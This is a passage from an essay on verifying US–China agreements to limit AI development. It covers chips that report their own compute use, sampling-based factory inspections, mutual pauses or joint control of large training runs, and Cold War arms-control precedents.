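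Security advice is harder to share than safety advice. RAND has already published its list of protections, so Chinese developers can follow it without American help. More specific advice could keep terrorists from stealing a Chinese AGI, but it would also make Chinese projects harder for American intelligence to watch. The United States might therefore help with protections against insiders and criminals but withhold what it knows about stopping the most capable states. It would also have to avoid describing its own defences in enough detail to help Chinese hackers.

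### Chips that report on themselves

A limit on AI development requires evidence that both sides are keeping to it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how AI chips themselves could supply this evidence. Each chip would share a sealed casing with a much simpler "guarantee processor".

1. The states agree on a rule, such as a maximum amount of computing for one training run.
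2. The guarantee processor monitors what the AI chip is doing and compares it with the rule.
3. It produces a short statement, such as "this chip took part in no run above the limit", and signs it with a secret digital key that never leaves the casing.
4. The other state uses a matching public key to confirm that a genuine device signed the statement and that nobody has altered it.

The other state would learn whether the chip had complied, but would not see the weights, the training data or the program. In principle, this nearly removes the trade-off between transparency and security. The same hardware could also enforce a rule by refusing to run computations that broke it.

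Somebody has to design a device that both governments trust. Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial security chips would be adequate, because companies design them quickly and for lower stakes. China might also suspect a hidden backdoor in an American design. People have long speculated that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

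Aarne and Petrie suggest that the rival countries could design the device together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, each country could make its own guarantee processor, and every AI chip would carry both. The chip would lock if the two processors' outputs differed, so neither country could cheat through its own processor alone. The processors would still need a casing that both countries trusted, and one country might fear that the other could use a hidden fault to shut down its chips.

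The factories would need supervision as well. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, inspectors from each bloc, random assignment of devices to customers and detailed examination of about one finished device in 1,000. If a cheat slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance that this examination would include at least one of them is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

The sampling would almost certainly detect tampering if 10,000 devices had been altered, but it would have only a 0.1 percent chance of detecting a single altered device. It is therefore much better at exposing a secret training programme, which needs many chips, than at preventing theft. Aarne and Petrie warn that one compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model, so they propose other layers of protection.

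A state could also evade the system by training on chips that lack the extra processor, which it might make in secret or save from those it already owns. The agreement would therefore need a register of advanced chips, a way to deal with existing ones, and a definition of which chips count. Aarne and Petrie think that a basic version could come fairly quickly and that intelligence agencies would help by looking for violations, but that high assurance would take longer.

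The hardest requirement may be protecting the hardware from its owner. RAND's levels concern thieves who have to break into a developer's systems, but a government that wanted to cheat on an agreement would already control the building and could spend years taking the devices apart. Developers can't yet keep out the best state attackers, so it isn't safe to assume that the hardware would withstand a state that already has it. The hardware could still make cheating slower and riskier, which may be enough if both sides prefer the agreement to a race.

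Better security for model weights would help rival states verify agreements on AI. Developers aiming for RAND's highest security level already need special hardware that runs a model without releasing its weights, and a similar sealed device could report on what it runs. But the United States would have to build that hardware so that Chinese experts could examine it, because China would have no reason to trust reports from secret American chips.

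### A pause or joint control

A mutual pause would stop training runs above an agreed size, at least until both countries knew how to make the next models safe. The largest data centres are hard to hide from satellites, which can count buildings and estimate power use without revealing anything about a model. Katzke and Futerman would add outside auditors, protection for whistleblowers and chips that report their own activity, so a state that cheated would have to evade several kinds of check.

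Even weak checks could make a secret project risky. Suppose a training run takes three months in a known data centre, and a state moves it to a hidden site with a tenth of the chips, where it takes 30 months. If the rival has a 5 percent chance of discovering the site each month, the chance of discovery before the run ends is 79 percent (1 − 0.95³⁰). With enough hidden chips to finish in three months, the chance would be only 14 percent, so the agreement would depend on keeping secret stocks of chips small.

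Better training methods would weaken any fixed limit on computing power. If they halved the computing power needed for a given model every year, after three years a state could stay within the limit and train a model that would originally have needed eight times the limit. The two countries would have to lower the limit regularly, and strict secrecy would make it hard to know how far to lower it. A developer that protected its algorithmic secrets very well might be much closer to AGI than the size of its training runs suggested.

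Poor security could also prevent a pause in AI development. If the leading state stopped while its model weights were easy to steal, its rival could use them to catch up before the pause ended. The leader would be more willing to stop if it could protect its models, but it would also have to let its rival check that it had stopped, because the rival could not otherwise tell a pause from secret research. The most useful agreement would therefore combine strong protection for weights and methods with open reporting on how much computing each site uses and for what general purpose.

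Under joint control, the countries would still train large models, but neither could start one of the largest runs without the other's approval. Chips could enforce this rule by requiring permission from both countries. Medical or scientific work could continue, but each government could veto the other's research and might use that veto as leverage in a dispute over trade or Taiwan.

Some people have proposed going further, with a single international project to build superintelligence. This would end the race between its members, as long as none of them kept a secret programme. But the project's staff would come from rival countries, and any of them might be a spy. The members would also have to agree who could hold the weights, and a theft by one of them could restart the race with far more powerful AI.

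In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled dangerous atomic work and inspected every country, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the system was in place. The Soviet Union objected to the inspections, to losing its veto over punishment for violations, and to the American monopoly in the meantime. China might similarly refuse to freeze its AI development while the United States kept a lead, and the United States might refuse to give up its lead before it had proof that China was complying.

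### Would rivals accept inspection?

Those who doubt that rival states can agree have plenty of recent evidence. Trump says the United States leads by at least a year and should not open its work to China, and he opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has publicly explained how it would monitor compliance with even that modest agreement. Beijing also has reason to be wary of inspections, which could reveal where it gets its chips and how it has worked around export controls. If one hidden programme could bring dominance, a government might consider any gap in the inspections unacceptable.

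Katzke and Futerman reply that rival states face a trust dilemma, in which a state cheats only if it thinks the other is cheating, so inspections don't have to catch everything. They say sceptics instead treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would take any chance to cheat. They also argue that an agreement would bring such large benefits that states should accept some risk of exposing secrets.

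Rival states have agreed to limited inspections before. Soviet leaders refused inspections on their territory for decades because they considered them a cover for spying, but in 1987 they accepted them in a treaty that banned a class of nuclear missiles. American inspectors were then stationed outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, where they could check vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile but had no right to wander through the factory. An AI agreement could similarly let inspectors check how many chips enter a site and how much power it uses before they ask to see what runs on the chips.

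The comparison with missiles is limited because an AI model can be sent over a network, and inspectors might learn enough to copy it. The 1987 treaty also removed weapons that both sides had already built, whereas an AGI agreement would require states to give up something they might still hope to build first.

The reply is strongest if both governments already prefer mutual restraint to winning. Katzke and Futerman derive that preference from their assumptions and do not show that any actual government holds it. Trump's statements suggest that Washington still values its lead highly, and better inspection technology would not change that. But the technology would take years to develop, so the two countries have reason to start developing it together now, in case an accident or a narrower lead makes restraint look more attractive.
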